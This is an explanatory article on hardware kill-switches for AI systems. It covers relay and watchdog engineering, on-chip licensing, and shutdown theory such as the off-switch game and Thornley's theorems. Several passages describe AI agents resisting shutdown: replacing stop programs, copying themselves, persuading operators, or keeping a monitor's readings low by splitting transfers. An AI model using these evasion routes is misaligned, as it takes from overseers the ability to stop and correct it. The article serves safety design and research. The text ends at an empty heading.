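# Hardware kill-switches for AI systems

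## The parts of a hardware kill-switch and the threats it answers

A hardware kill-switch for AI stops or isolates the computers running an AI model, using circuits or wiring that the model's software cannot override. A person can trigger it, or a monitor can trigger it automatically when a measurement crosses a limit. The idea comes from the emergency stops on factory machines, trains and boats. Unlike those machines, an AI system may be able to tamper with other software, and it usually runs on many computers at once. In 2025 Richard Ho, head of hardware at OpenAI, called for real-time kill-switches inside AI clusters, according to TechRadar's *The models are really devious*.

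How useful a kill-switch is depends on whether it fires when it should, whether anything can prevent it from firing, and what shutting down one set of machines achieves. A switch can do well on one of these and badly on the others.

### From a reading to a stopped rack

One rack of the DGX GB200, a machine from the chip designer NVIDIA, holds 72 GPUs and draws about 120 kilowatts, according to the *Hardware* page of NVIDIA's manual. A GPU (graphics processing unit) is the most familiar kind of accelerator, a chip that does most of the arithmetic of an AI model. Alternating current arrives from a panel elsewhere in the building. Eight power shelves in the rack convert it to direct current at about 50 volts, and a metal bus bar carries the current to every tray.

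Suppose the operator now adds a kill-switch. A relay, a switch that an electromagnet holds closed, sits on the supply to the power shelves. A small separate computer, the monitor, powers the electromagnet and shares no processor or control network with the rack. Several times a second, it measures one quantity, such as the volume of data leaving the rack for the internet. If a reading exceeds the limit and the next few confirm it, the monitor cuts the current to the electromagnet. A spring then opens the relay, the shelves lose their supply, the voltage on the bus bar collapses, and all 72 GPUs stop mid-calculation, without any program on the rack being involved.

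Something close to an automatic kill-switch already exists for coolant leaks. NVIDIA's *Base Command Manager Integration with Building Management System* recommends a procedure in which a leak in one compute tray starts a shutdown timer on the tray's baseboard management controller (BMC), a small separate computer on the server's board that can monitor the server and switch its power remotely. If the leak is at rack level, the management software shuts off the power shelf's direct-current output. Automatic trips, in which a switch fires and the system goes to its stopped state, are therefore ordinary plant engineering. Unlike a leak, however, an AI system might tamper with the sensor meant to detect it.

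The imagined switch has the five parts that any such switch needs: a sensor, decision logic, a signal path, an actuator and a stopped state. A fault in any one can make the other four useless.

The sensor may stick at a normal reading, or it may measure something that does not track the danger. Either fault could keep the switch from ever firing, even if everything from the decision onward works. Outbound traffic, for example, is a poor measure of danger when a model can do harm with a few short messages. A model that can find out which quantity the monitor reads may also be able to keep it low. Designers tend to leave detection to others. *Guillotine* (Mickens, Radway and Netravali, 2025) proposes a computer architecture for confining dangerous AI models but treats the misbehaviour detector as a black box and only sketches some candidates. *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI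 Performance* (Ma and Forzani, 2026) sets detection aside as a separate research problem.

The decision logic determines from the reading whether to trigger the switch. A tight limit causes false trips, which stop the system when nothing is wrong, while a loose one causes missed trips, where the switch fails to stop the system when something is wrong. When a person decides, errors have other causes. Michael Vermeer, a physical scientist at the research organisation RAND, told USA Today that operators who aren't liable for failing to use a switch are very unlikely to use it, since shutting down a data centre also stops everyone else's work there. Mickens and colleagues worry about administrators who have been deceived by a model, so they propose a vote among seven, with three votes needed to tighten the model's confinement and five to loosen it. If a model won over four of the seven, it would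 still be one vote short of loosening its confinement, and the other three could still tighten it.

On the signal path, the message may fail to arrive, or a false one may arrive in its place. Ma and Forzani propose that the chip check each external trigger cryptographically. This guards against forged triggers but not blocked ones, so designers also choose fail-safe polarity, meaning that a broken wire or dead controller causes a stop. The relay above is fail-safe because it opens when the current disappears. In Guillotine, the control console and the processors that supervise the model exchange periodic messages called heartbeats, and a missed heartbeat takes the whole system offline.

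The actuator can jam, or it can cut too little power. Each of the GB200 rack's eight power shelves can deliver 33 kilowatts, so four of them, delivering 132 kilowatts, could power the entire rack. NVIDIA provides this redundancy so that the rack keeps running if a power supply fails, but the rack would also keep running if a kill-switch relay disconnected only half the shelves.

Finally, a system that looks stopped may not be fully or permanently stopped. In a safety notice for one of its systems, NVIDIA warns that the power button does not completely turn off the power, and that standby power stays on while the system is plugged in. If a scheduler restarts the job as soon as the power comes back, the operator has only paused it.

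### Where a model runs, and where to cut it off

A model that isn't running is a very large file of numbers on a storage drive. To run it, the host processors (the server's ordinary CPUs) copy those numbers into the memory of the accelerators (here, GPUs). In the setup Mickens and colleagues describe, requests then wait in a queue, and the CPUs distribute them among the GPUs and move data back and forth while the GPUs do most of the computation. GPU memory also caches the text generated so far and intermediate results. The CPUs control the model's access to outside services and devices. So when an AI agent (a model with software around it that lets it run commands and use other programs) opens a file or contacts a website, that action goes through the host, even though the GPUs did the arithmetic behind it.

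Each of the GB200's 18 compute trays holds four GPUs, two CPUs, some local drives and several network cards. Fast links called NVLink join all 72 GPUs in the rack. A cluster network carries traffic between servers working on the same job, and another network connects them to storage and the outside world. A much slower management network connects the BMCs.

NVIDIA's *System Hardware & Components* describes another component on the outward route in the newer GB300 rack, a data processing unit (DPU). The DPU is a network card with its own processors that works independently of the host. In the mode the document recommends, network traffic to the host must first pass through software on the DPU.

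A kill-switch can act at any of these points, and its reach depends on which one. Cutting the building's power supply shuts down a rack or more. A BMC can switch off one tray, which would probably also crash any job spread across the other trays. Blocking traffic at the DPU closes the route to the outside, but the GPUs can still exchange data over NVLink. Circuits inside the accelerator can stop that one chip wherever it is. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) lists chip kill-switches and interconnect limits among controls at the data-centre level, and puts specialised hardware features and software monitoring under separate headings. The division matters because data-centre controls depend on someone trustworthy controlling the building.

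### What each kind of stop preserves

Cutting the power is the bluntest option and the hardest to resist. It also destroys evidence, because working memory loses its contents without power. The cached text and intermediate results disappear, leaving investigators with only what is on the drives. Every other job on the same supply stops too. Guillotine's "offline" level goes further by physically disconnecting the network and power cables in a way that staff can reverse. Two harsher levels damage the cables or destroy the equipment, for instance by fire or flooding.

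Halting the chip stops the calculation but leaves the power on, so memory survives. Guillotine, a design for which Mickens and colleagues report no prototype, uses separate supervising processors that can pause the processors running the model's code, read their memory and registers, step them forward one instruction at a time, and then resume them or power them down. This is far more useful to an investigator than a rack without power. But this kind of halt is more complex than a relay, which relies on a spring, because it needs special circuits and correct supervising software.

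A network cut lets the model keep computing but stops it from acting on anything outside. Guillotine's version, "severed", blocks every channel in or out but keeps the model's processors powered, so that examiners can read the memory or feed the model simulated inputs and watch what it does. Severing also removes most of the computing power, because the GPUs sit behind those same channels. On an ordinary server, the model would continue at full speed after the network cable was pulled. An agent with access to the local drives could keep altering them, including the logs, so evidence present at the time of the cut may be gone an hour later.

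Throttling means slowing a chip by limiting its resources instead of stopping it. In simulations of an NVIDIA A100, an older data-centre GPU, Ma and Forzani found that cutting a single memory resource to an eighth could reduce performance by up to 80 percent, so a one-hour calculation could take five hours. Throttling preserves the data in memory, and most of the non-AI programs they tried slowed far less. They think it is the right response to an uncertain alarm because it leaves time to investigate, and that a full shutdown makes sense only when the threat is certain and severe.

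That is persuasive for long projects, such as a search for software flaws that takes days. It is much less persuasive for short ones, because an agent needs very few words to delete a database or send out a stolen password. If a task takes a few seconds, making it take five times as long still leaves it under a minute.

### Three threats, and why one switch does not cover them

The simplest threat is a malfunction, such as a runaway job, a frozen controller or a leak. An ordinary software command is often enough to stop it, but hardware is useful because a crashed host may be unable to carry out the command. The standard remedy is a watchdog, which is a timer or separate processor that stops or resets a system when an expected health signal does not arrive. The designer's concern is reliability, since nothing is trying to defeat the switch.

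Ma and Forzani describe a dilemma in which an AI agent is useful only if its operator grants it wide privileges, but it could misuse those privileges. To stop an agent through software, the operator's tool sends a command to a program on the host, and the operating system ends the agent's process. An agent with administrator rights on that host could replace the receiving program, change the settings that determine whose commands are accepted, disable the monitor, or start a second copy of itself before the first one ends. *Hardware-Enforced AI Kill-Switch via Trusted Monitor* (Forzani, 2026), a Princeton thesis, attributes this weakness to software safeguards operating in the same layer as the model they constrain.

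One alternative is to train models for corrigibility, which means not resisting correction or shutdown by those responsible for them. Ma and Forzani object that nobody can yet reliably verify a model's intent. The worry is no longer purely theoretical, since OpenAI overhauled its response system in 2026 after agents escaped their intended controls, according to Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026).

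The relay looks strong against such an agent because no instruction running on the rack can close an open contact. But it is only as strong as its separation from the system it controls. Engineers call a control out-of-band when it uses separate hardware and connections from the system it monitors, and in practice this separation is a matter of degree. For the management servers of a GB300 installation, NVIDIA specifies baseboard management controllers (BMCs) whose network address the server's own software can discover. Knowing the address does not give the software access to the controller, but it is a first step. Mickens and colleagues also consider that a model might persuade technicians to alter the hardware, so they call for tamper-evident equipment and regular human inspection.

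Shutting down the hardware in one place may not stop an AI system. Vermeer told USA Today that stopping one at the scale of a building "could be trivially easy", but Axios points out that powerful systems run across many machines and can't be shut off at a single point. In the USA Today report, Thinh Nguyen, a law professor at the University of Florida, says the harness, the software that turns a model into an agent, may be only 20 to 30 lines of code. He says it can run anywhere on the internet and switch to another company's model when the first one stops responding. He concludes that only shutting down the whole internet would guarantee a stop.

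This seems right when the harness contains the harmful instructions. If the problem is one particular model's behavior, a substitute model may not continue it, so stopping the few sites that run the original could be enough.

The remaining threat is someone who physically holds the chips, whether a thief, a smuggler, or an owner who defies an order to stop. That person can defeat a relay on a cable by bridging it with a piece of wire or moving the trays to another rack. There is also no reliable way to send an "off" signal to chips that are in an unknown place, shielded and disconnected from the internet, as Petrie (2025) observes in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*.

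Petrie proposes a dead-man's switch inside the chip, which stops the chip from working unless permission to run keeps being renewed. A small circuit holds a usage allowance. A signed licence adds to the allowance, and each operation reduces it. When it reaches zero, the circuit stops performing some essential function of the chip. The allowance starts at zero whenever the chip powers on, so unplugging the chip does not get around the limit. Petrie would put thousands of these circuits in each chip, so that an attacker would have to disable most of them without breaking the logic they control. He mainly wants to guard against a clandestine project with a billion dollars and hardware expertise.

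Two on-chip designs can assume different attackers. Ma and Forzani allow for an adversary with physical access but assume that nobody can alter the on-chip circuits. Petrie also considers attackers who edit the circuits with ion beams or disturb them with lasers.

The designs also differ in speed. Petrie suggests licences that last for days, so that a network fault does not shut down legitimate users. A chip with a fresh licence could therefore run for days after the authoriser refused to issue another. That delay is tolerable if the chip has been stolen, but it makes licensing close to useless on its own against an agent in the middle of an attack. The relay acts at once but does nothing about theft, so an operator who fears both threats needs both mechanisms.

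Building the switch into the chip also creates a new target. NVIDIA's *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware* argues that such kill-switches create single points of failure. NVIDIA has an interest in the matter because it sells the chips, but Petrie's own list of attacks partly supports the objection. Someone who stole the authorisation keys could issue unlimited licences, and someone who destroyed every copy of them would permanently disable the chips. Petrie proposes keeping encrypted backups in several places and requiring several independent parties to act together to use the keys.

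## What shutdown theory says about an external switch

A power relay needs to be out of a model's reach only if the model might interfere with it. Since at least 2010, philosophers and computer scientists have studied why an AI system might do that, and how to build one that wouldn't. Most of this work is about designing the AI, not the switch, but it helps show which incentives a switch removes and which it leaves in place.

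### Why a system with a goal might avoid being stopped

Suppose an AI system picks whichever action best serves some goal. For almost any goal, the system will do worse if it stops running. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) repeats a line from co-author Stuart Russell: "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". Staying on is therefore useful to the system even if nobody programmed in a wish to survive.

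Here, as in *The shutdown problem* (Thornley, 2024), saying that a system "wants" or "prefers" something means only that it acts as if it did, much as a chess program acts as if it wants checkmate. Thornley's example of a harmless system is MuZero, a game-playing program from DeepMind. MuZero doesn't know that people could shut it down and has no way to prevent it, so people alone decide whether it stops. If a system understands its situation and can act on it, its own preferences also affect whether it stops.

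Thorstad (2026) disputes how far this argument reaches in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*. He points out that a system may have several goals, and respect for human wishes could be one of them. Staying on might serve one goal and damage another, so the argument implies nothing about the system's behaviour until someone specifies the goals and their weights. He adds that a catastrophe would frustrate many goals, which weakens the argument in the cases that worry people most.

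Thorstad also examines a formal version, a 2023 result by Krakovna and Kramar. They assume that training is equally likely to produce any reward function that fits the training data. For each such function that favours shutting down in a new situation, they can construct others that favour carrying on, by swapping the reward for being off with the reward for a state the system can keep revisiting. On that assumption, resistance to shutdown looks very likely. Thorstad replies that trained models generalise. A model that has learned not to steal a garden snake probably won't steal an albino one, even if it has never seen one. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) makes a related objection to earlier work by Turner and colleagues, that how an agent would act under most rearrangements of its values is little evidence of how it will act under the values it has.

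These objections to the claim that nearly every capable AI will resist shutdown seem right, but the case for a kill-switch needs only a much weaker claim. Some current models have already evaded shutdown in some experiments, and a switch may be worth having even if only a few systems would ever resist it.

### Corrigibility and utility indifference

*Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015) sets four requirements for a corrigible system. It must tolerate, and preferably assist, its programmers' attempts to alter it or turn it off. It must not manipulate or deceive them. It must tend to repair safety measures such as shutdown buttons when they break, or at least report the breakage. It must preserve the programmers' ability to correct it, even as it modifies itself or builds new systems.

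To find out whether any set of goals would produce this behaviour, they analysed a toy model with three steps. The agent acts, the programmers press a shutdown button or don't, and the agent acts again. The agent maximises a utility function, a rule that gives every outcome a score. The programmers have one function for normal work, U_N, and another that rewards shutting down, U_S, and they want to combine the two so that the agent:

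- shuts down if someone presses the button
- has no reason to prevent the press
- has no reason to cause the press
- builds other agents only if those agents obey shutdown commands too
- otherwise gets on with its normal work.

The obvious combined utility function applies U_N if nobody presses the button and U_S if somebody does. Suppose normal work is worth 100 to the agent and shutting down is worth 10. The agent then gains 90 by keeping the button unpressed, and it will give up some of that gain to deceive the programmers or block their way. If shutting down is worth 1,000 instead, the agent gains by getting the button pressed. If it can't reach the button itself, it may do something harmful to alarm the programmers into pressing it.

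Armstrong (2010), in *Utility indifference*, had suggested making the AI indifferent between the two outcomes. In the version that Soares and colleagues analyse, an agent that took first action a and then saw the button pressed scores U_S plus a correction:

f(a) = E[U_N | no press, a] − E[U_S | press, a]

E[ ] means the average the agent expects. The correction's first term gives the agent what it would have expected from carrying on, and the second subtracts what it expects from shutting down. Its total expectation is therefore the same with or without a press, so it won't give up anything to change the odds of one. It also shuts down when told to, because the correction doesn't depend on its final action.

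The agent has no incentive to keep the shutdown mechanism working either. Soares and colleagues imagine it writing control software for construction machinery. If code that halts the machines on command is even slightly inconvenient to write, the agent leaves it out, because the correction offsets any utility it would lose when a shutdown goes wrong.

The other failure is that the agent has a reason to get the button pressed when its luck is bad. Under the formula, it values each plan by what it expects to get *given that nobody presses the button*. Suppose it gets 10 if a coin lands heads and 0 if it lands tails, so that watching the toss is worth 5. If it builds an arm that presses the button on tails, an unpressed button guarantees heads and the plan scores 10, so it builds the arm. An agent that couldn't reach the button might commit itself to doing damage after bad luck, so that people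 would press it.

Soares and colleagues think a different way of calculating expectations might solve the coin problem. They find the construction problem harder, because the compensation that causes it is central to the method. They also doubt that anyone has properly defined "shut down" for an agent in the middle of a physical task. If the agent is operating heavy machinery, stopping immediately could endanger people nearby. A relay has the same problem, because it can only stop things immediately.

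### The off-switch game

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues start from a different kind of agent, a robot that tries to maximise the human's utility but isn't sure what that utility is. The robot is considering an action worth U to the human, where U may be positive or negative. It can act immediately, bypassing the off switch, which yields U. It can switch itself off, which yields 0. Or it can defer by announcing the action and waiting for the human to allow it or press the switch.

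Without the human's help, the robot's best option is worth max(E[U], 0), since it acts if the average looks good and otherwise switches itself off. Now suppose the human judges perfectly. She allows the action when U is positive and stops it when U is negative, so deferring is worth E[max(U, 0)]. In every possible case max(U, 0) is at least as large as U and at least as large as 0. Its average must therefore be at least as large as both E[U] and 0, which gives

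E[max(U, 0)] ≥ max(E[U], 0).

Deferring is never worse. It is strictly better whenever the robot thinks the action could turn out either way.

If an action is worth +10 with probability 0.9 and −20 with probability 0.1, acting immediately has an expected value of 9 − 2 = 7. Deferring to a perfect judge has an expected value of 9, because she allows the action when it is worth +10 and blocks it when it is worth −20, for an outcome of 0.

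If the supervisor blocks a good action with probability e and allows a bad one with the same probability, the first error lowers the expected value of deferring by 9e and the second by 2e. Deferring is then worth 9 − 11e, which exceeds the 7 from acting only if e is below 2/11, or about 0.18. A robot that thinks its supervisor gets one decision in five wrong would therefore expect to do better by bypassing her.

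The robot's confidence matters as much as the supervisor's skill. If the robot puts the chance of harm at 1 percent instead of 10, acting is worth 9.7 and deferring is worth 9.9 − 10.1e, where e is the supervisor's error rate, so deferring is better only if e is under about 2 percent. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues warn that an overconfident agent will be hard to correct and an underconfident one will be ineffective. They accept that deference is sometimes wrong, as it would be for a self-driving car to let a toddler switch it off on the way to preschool.

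For a robot whose beliefs about U follow a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ², they calculate the advantage of deferring as

Δ = σ² · E[π′] − |μ| · Pr(C).

Here π′ is the rate at which the human's probability of allowing an action rises with the action's value, and Pr(C) is the chance that she overrules the robot's best guess. Deferring therefore helps the robot when it is uncertain and her decisions track the value of the action, and hurts it when she overrules it for no good reason.

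Later papers relax the assumptions. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) allows any beliefs and any pattern of human error, and finds that the robot's choice depends on five statistics. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) shows that a robot with no uncertainty will disable its switch if the human is less than fully rational. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) covers cases where the human and the AI see different things, and finds that telling the human more, or the AI less, sometimes makes the AI defer less.

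The original game also assumes that the human's decision is the robot's only source of information about U. As Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge, a robot with other sources might disable its switch, learn more, and then decide for itself. The game also shows only why a correctly built agent would defer, not how to build one. Soares and colleagues had already raised this deeper difficulty, pointing out that uncertainty helps only if the programmers correctly specify how the agent should resolve it. An agent told to maximise people's "internal satisfaction" might investigate whether opiates or stimulants work better, and then resist anyone who tried to stop it drugging people.

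### Learning to avoid interruptions

An agent can also learn to resist shutdown by trial and error, without reasoning about its switch. *Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) describes a warehouse robot that gets a reward of 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors and 1 for carrying a box in from outside. It rains half the time, and when it does, a person shuts the robot down and carries it inside, so it gets no reward. The average reward for carrying is therefore 0.5, which is less than the reward for sorting. This gives the robot a reason to stay indoors, although its owner thinks the outdoor job matters more.

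Orseau and Armstrong's remedy is to treat an interruption as a temporary takeover of the agent's behaviour, instead of as part of the task. They call an agent safely interruptible if, after many interruptions, it still learns to act as though no more were coming. Some standard learning methods, such as Q-learning, already meet this definition. Q-learning scores each action by assuming that the best available action will follow, so it ignores what the interruption forced the agent to do. Another method, Sarsa, doesn't meet the definition because it learns from the action that actually came next, even if that action was forced. With a small change, Sarsa can be made safely interruptible by having it learn, after an interruption, from the action it would have chosen itself. Orseau and Armstrong also prove a weaker version of the result for an idealised agent that can learn any deterministic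 environment a computer could simulate.

The result covers automatic triggers as well as human ones. In one of Orseau and Armstrong's examples, a detector stops a robot at the edge of a cliff. But a hardware cut does not easily meet some of the result's conditions. An interruption that always fires in a given situation can keep the agent from exploring enough to learn the task, so the proofs use interruptions that take effect only some of the time at first and become certain in the limit, whereas a relay with a fixed threshold fires every time. Discarding the interrupted runs does not solve the problem, since Orseau and Armstrong warn that this is likely to introduce its own bias. An automatic trip that fires repeatedly during training could therefore teach a model to avoid whatever sets it off.

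The proofs also assume that the designer has written a correct reward function, and Orseau and Armstrong leave open whether policy-search methods can be made safely interruptible. That question matters because developers commonly train language models with such methods. Safe interruptibility is also narrower than corrigibility, and Yudkowsky's *Interruptibility* classes it as one subproblem of it. An agent that acts as if nobody will ever interrupt it has no reason to resist the switch or to keep it working.

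### Thornley's theorems and the replies to them

Thornley asks how far the problem extends beyond the agents in these models. He considers an agent that can leave a shutdown button alone, try to prevent someone from pressing it, or try to get someone to press it. He proves that an agent that meets six conditions will reliably try to prevent the press whenever it prefers the result of staying on, and will reliably try to cause the press whenever it prefers the result of stopping. Most of the conditions seem sensible, such as thinking one step ahead and favouring a higher chance of a better outcome. The most contestable condition is that the agent doesn't care about tampering with the button, apart from its consequences.

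Thornley's next theorem shows why it is difficult for an agent to have no preference about stopping. For example, an agent might discover facts and prefer more facts to fewer, whether its run is short or long. If each run can yield zero to five facts, there are 36 ways to pair a short run with a long one. If the agent's preferences are complete, meaning that it either prefers one of any two options or is exactly indifferent between them, at most 6 of those pairs can be ties. The agent therefore prefers one run to the other in at least 30 pairs, and in many situations such a preference gives it a reason to meddle with the button.

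His remaining theorem shows that a patient agent, one that will accept a little less now for more later, will in some cases also accept less now to control the button later. The more patient the agent is, the more it will give up. This result is uncomfortable because much of an agent's usefulness comes from discrimination and patience.

Thornley proposes dropping completeness, so that an agent could have firm preferences among runs of the same length and none between runs of different lengths. Thornley, Cullen and others have since trained agents in small grid worlds. These agents choose at random between long and short runs, and collect nearly as many coins as possible within each. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) also uses incomplete preferences, and treats shutdown as a special case of a wider family of games that includes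 the off-switch game.

Thorstad thinks this gives up too much. In his example, pressing a button extends the run from two steps to five, and the longer run has more coins to collect. An ordinary agent always presses the button, while the new kind presses it only some of the time, however many coins it could collect. That is a real loss if the operators would have welcomed the longer run. But if the button controls an actual kill-switch, the operators want an agent that won't work to gain more time for itself.

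Thorstad also replies that an AI might prefer to carry on but still prefer to stop if asked. His dog, for example, would rather eat something disgusting than drop it, but drops it when told to. A request to stop is also evidence, because people who urgently want a system stopped may have seen a danger that it missed. Thornley anticipates part of this reply. He doubts that developers could be confident they had instilled a strong and general enough aversion to tampering, because the behaviour of trained systems is so hard to predict. Thorstad answers that an AI that sometimes disobeys is still very different from one that causes a catastrophe after emphatic warnings.

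He has a point about catastrophes. But an operator may also need to stop an agent that is deleting a customer's database, and in that situation, an agent's occasional disobedience is almost enough reason to need an external switch.

### What a cut outside the model's reach changes

An external switch is meant to put a capable agent in MuZero's position, where stopping doesn't depend on the agent's cooperation. The chance that the agent stops is the chance that somebody or something triggers the switch, multiplied by the chance that the switch then works. A well-isolated relay makes the switch almost certain to work once triggered, whatever the agent prefers, but it doesn't prevent the agent from making the trigger less likely.

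Suppose that staying on is worth 100 to the agent, stopping is worth 0, and the operator will trigger the switch with probability 0.5. The agent would gain 50 by disabling the relay. Isolating the relay removes that option, but the agent can still gain 40 if it lowers the probability to 0.1, either by persuading the operator or by making the sensor's readings look normal. Armstrong made a similar point in 2010 with the example of a person in a room with a finger on a detonator, ready to destroy a disloyal AI. To avoid destruction, the AI would just have to take control of the explosives, the detonators or the person.

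Of the four conditions for corrigibility, the relay enforces only the part of the first about turning the system off. An agent behind a relay may still deceive its operators. It won't report a broken sensor, and it may start copies of itself on machines that have no relay.

Soares and colleagues object to controlling a flawed agent by adding a mechanism that works against it. They write that if a toaster's design burns the bread, the designers shouldn't add a refrigerating element to counteract the heating coil. An agent with a reason to resist will keep searching for a gap, and the designers may have missed one. This is a strong argument against relying on a switch instead of fixing the agent, but a weaker one against doing both, because stopping a flawed agent gives programmers the chance to retrain it, and corrigibility is meant to allow such correction.

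A power cut alone also does not use the mechanism that Thorstad describes, because the model receives no request to obey. Operators could send an ordinary shutdown request first and cut the power only if the model ignores it. A cooperative system would then stop cleanly, but a hostile one would get a few seconds' warning, which might be enough time to evade the shutdown.

### When a metric replaces the human's judgement

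An automatic trip replaces the human in the off-switch game with a sensor and a threshold. Whether the agent still has a reason to defer depends on how closely the trips correspond to harm.

At one extreme, the switch trips at random, regardless of U, which Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare to lightning. If the switch allows a random 80 percent of actions, deferring in the worked example is worth 0.8 × 7 = 5.6, against 7 for acting immediately. Deferring to a random switch can never beat the better of acting and switching off, so it has no benefit.

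A useful metric does better than that, but its two kinds of error have different costs. Let F be the chance of a false trip when the action is good, and M the chance of a missed trip when it is bad. Deferring is worth 9 − 9F − 2M, which beats acting if

9F + 2M < 2.

In this example, a false trip discourages the agent from deferring 4.5 times as much as a missed one. If the false-trip rate F is 0.25, deferring is worth at most 6.75, even if the monitor catches every harmful action. If F is 0.05, the agent will accept a monitor that misses three-quarters of harmful actions. The agent may therefore accept a switch that is nearly useless to its operator.

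If the bad outcome is worth −200 instead of −20, acting is worth −11, and the agent's best alternative is to switch itself off for 0. Deferring to the monitor with a false-alarm rate F of 0.25 is then worth 6.75 if it misses nothing, so the monitor is well worth having. Operators most need a kill-switch when they believe the bad outcome is worth −200 and the agent believes it is worth −20, but that is also when the off-switch game gives the agent the least reason to accept one.

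Even a loyal agent could then work against the trip. If it believes that a quarter of its good work will set off the alarm, it may conclude that keeping the reading low serves its users better. It might, for example, split one large data transfer into many small ones. That would stop the reading from tracking the harm and make the switch less informative for everybody. Isolating the relay doesn't prevent this, because the agent can lower the reading without touching the relay.

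In the game, the human decides before the robot acts, so a stop is worth exactly 0. But an automatic trip usually fires after something measurable has begun, when part of the harm may already be done.

Automatic trips might help with one unusual design, an AI whose goal is to be shut down. *Shutdown-seeking AI* (Goldstein and Robinson, 2024) proposes this goal so that an AI that escaped control would turn itself off instead of harming people. The standard objection, from Soares and colleagues, is that such an AI would manipulate or threaten people into pressing the button. Goldstein and Robinson think this problem is less serious. A trip that fires on something harmless, such as high network traffic, would give the AI an easier way to get shut down, but one that fires only on signs of damage would give it a reason to do damage.

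### Buying time for imperfect alignment

A hardware switch can be useful even if it wouldn't stop every AI. *Dead-switches as AI safety tools*, an online forum post, argues that it may be impossible to align a superintelligence but possible to control the weaker systems that come before it. It proposes a dead-man's switch for a whole GPU cluster, using a mechanical timer on the power supply that staff must keep resetting. If an AI in training seized control and staff couldn't or wouldn't reset the timer, the timer would run out and cut the power, ending the takeover. The post concedes that a powerful superintelligence could get round any switch that people make.

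One commenter replies that the timer works only if the model stays on machines that have one. The developer could never release the model openly, and would have to prevent it from copying itself elsewhere or persuading somebody to copy it. The commenter says that anyone who could guarantee all that has probably solved alignment already.

That last step goes too far, because keeping a large file inside a building is a security problem, and a developer could manage it, at least against today's models, without knowing how to give an AI good values. It does become harder to guarantee as models get better at finding software flaws and at persuasion. Another commenter warns that someone with access to the switch could threaten an AI that wants to stay on, and so make it do what they want.

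Soares and colleagues argue that limits that look solid to their designers may not hold against a smarter-than-human agent. Such an agent could behave well until it had a copy elsewhere, or make itself so useful that nobody wanted to let the timer run out. A dead-man's switch has an advantage over an ordinary one because the agent must keep winning the operators' approval instead of merely avoiding their alarm. With a weekly timer, though, it needs that approval only once a week.

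Both sides could be right about different systems. A model that doesn't know about its switch, or can't influence the people and sensors that trigger it, is close to MuZero's position. For such a model, the switch gives developers time to find and correct mistakes. That time ends when the model can plan around the trigger, and a capable model may give no sign that it can.

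## Reliability evidence from industrial emergency stops and watchdogs

A relay that a model can't reach may still fail to open because its contacts have stuck or somebody wired it wrongly. Factories, power stations and oil rigs have relied on automatic stops for decades, and investigators have examined many that failed. Their findings are good evidence about whether a switch works when it should, provided nobody is interfering with it.

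### Fail-safe polarity

The relay imagined earlier, on the supply to a rack's power shelves, is an energise-to-run design, because the rack runs only while current flows through the electromagnet. In an energise-to-trip design, the control wire normally carries no current, and the monitor stops the rack by sending current through it. Both designs do the same job while their parts work, but they behave differently when a part breaks.

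| Fault | Energise-to-run | Energise-to-trip |
|---|---|---|
| Cut wire between the monitor and the relay | Stops | Keeps running, unprotected |
| Dead controller that sends nothing | Stops | Keeps running, unprotected |
| Lost power to the switch's own circuit | Stops | Keeps running, unprotected |
| Controller frozen in its normal state | Keeps running, unprotected | Keeps running, unprotected |
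| Relay contacts welded shut | Keeps running, unprotected | Keeps running, unprotected |

With energise-to-run, a cut wire causes a false trip that stops the rack, so the operator learns about the fault immediately, whereas with energise-to-trip it may go unnoticed until somebody needs the switch. Railways and trucks use a mechanical form of energise-to-run, in which air pressure holds the brakes off and a burst hose applies them. In many nuclear reactors, electromagnets hold the control rods above the core, and the rods fall in if the power fails.

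De-energise-to-trip designs cause more false trips. A loose connector on one rack could interrupt a training job that runs across hundreds of racks, so an operator who cares mainly about uptime has a reason to prefer energise-to-trip.

Polarity doesn't protect against welded contacts. Relays that switch heavy currents can weld shut after many operations, and the machine then keeps running even after the electromagnet is switched off. Industrial safety relays therefore put two sets of contacts in series, so that one set can still break the circuit if the other has welded. A feedback circuit also checks that both sets opened, and blocks the next start if either didn't. But a weld is detected only when the relay operates, so it may go unnoticed for months on a rack that runs that long without stopping.

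### How a watchdog catches a frozen controller

A monitor can also freeze while it is still powering the electromagnet, and the usual protection against that is a watchdog. For example, the monitor might take a reading every 200 milliseconds, compare it with the limit, and then send a heartbeat to a separate timer. Each heartbeat resets the timer to 500 milliseconds, and it counts down until the next one arrives. If one heartbeat goes missing, the next still arrives in time, but if two in a row go missing, the count reaches zero and the timer cuts the current to the electromagnet.

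A latch then keeps the current off, even if the heartbeats start again. Without one, a monitor that kept freezing and recovering would switch the rack on and off repeatedly. Somebody has to find out what went wrong and reset the latch by hand. *Safety of machinery*, iTeh Standards' summary of the international standard for emergency stop buttons on machines, describes similar rules. The stop must last until someone resets it where it was triggered, and the reset may permit a restart but not cause one.

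Many ordinary computer watchdogs have no latch. They reset the processor and let it start again, which is sensible for a crashed router but not for a model that an operator stopped because it was attacking something. A latch would also stop the job scheduler from restarting the model automatically.

It is safer for the monitor to send a heartbeat only after it has completed a full check. If a background routine sends heartbeats automatically, they may continue after the program that compares readings with the limit has crashed.

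A watchdog can also fail together with the monitor it watches. Both may take their timing from the same oscillator, a component that ticks at a steady rate. If it stops, the monitor freezes and the timer stops counting, so the 500 milliseconds never run out. The two can also fail together if they share a power supply. A complete power failure still opens an energise-to-run relay, but a voltage sag, or a surge that damages both circuits, may make the monitor and the timer malfunction at the same time.

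Another weakness of a simple watchdog is that it checks only whether heartbeats come often enough. A program stuck in a short loop might send thousands a second, each resetting the timer. A windowed watchdog also trips if a heartbeat comes too early. In this example, it might accept heartbeats only between 150 and 250 milliseconds after the previous one. That catches both the runaway loop and an oscillator running much too fast. It tolerates less delay than the simple version, so it will cause more false trips if the monitor's timing is uneven.

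### Stop categories

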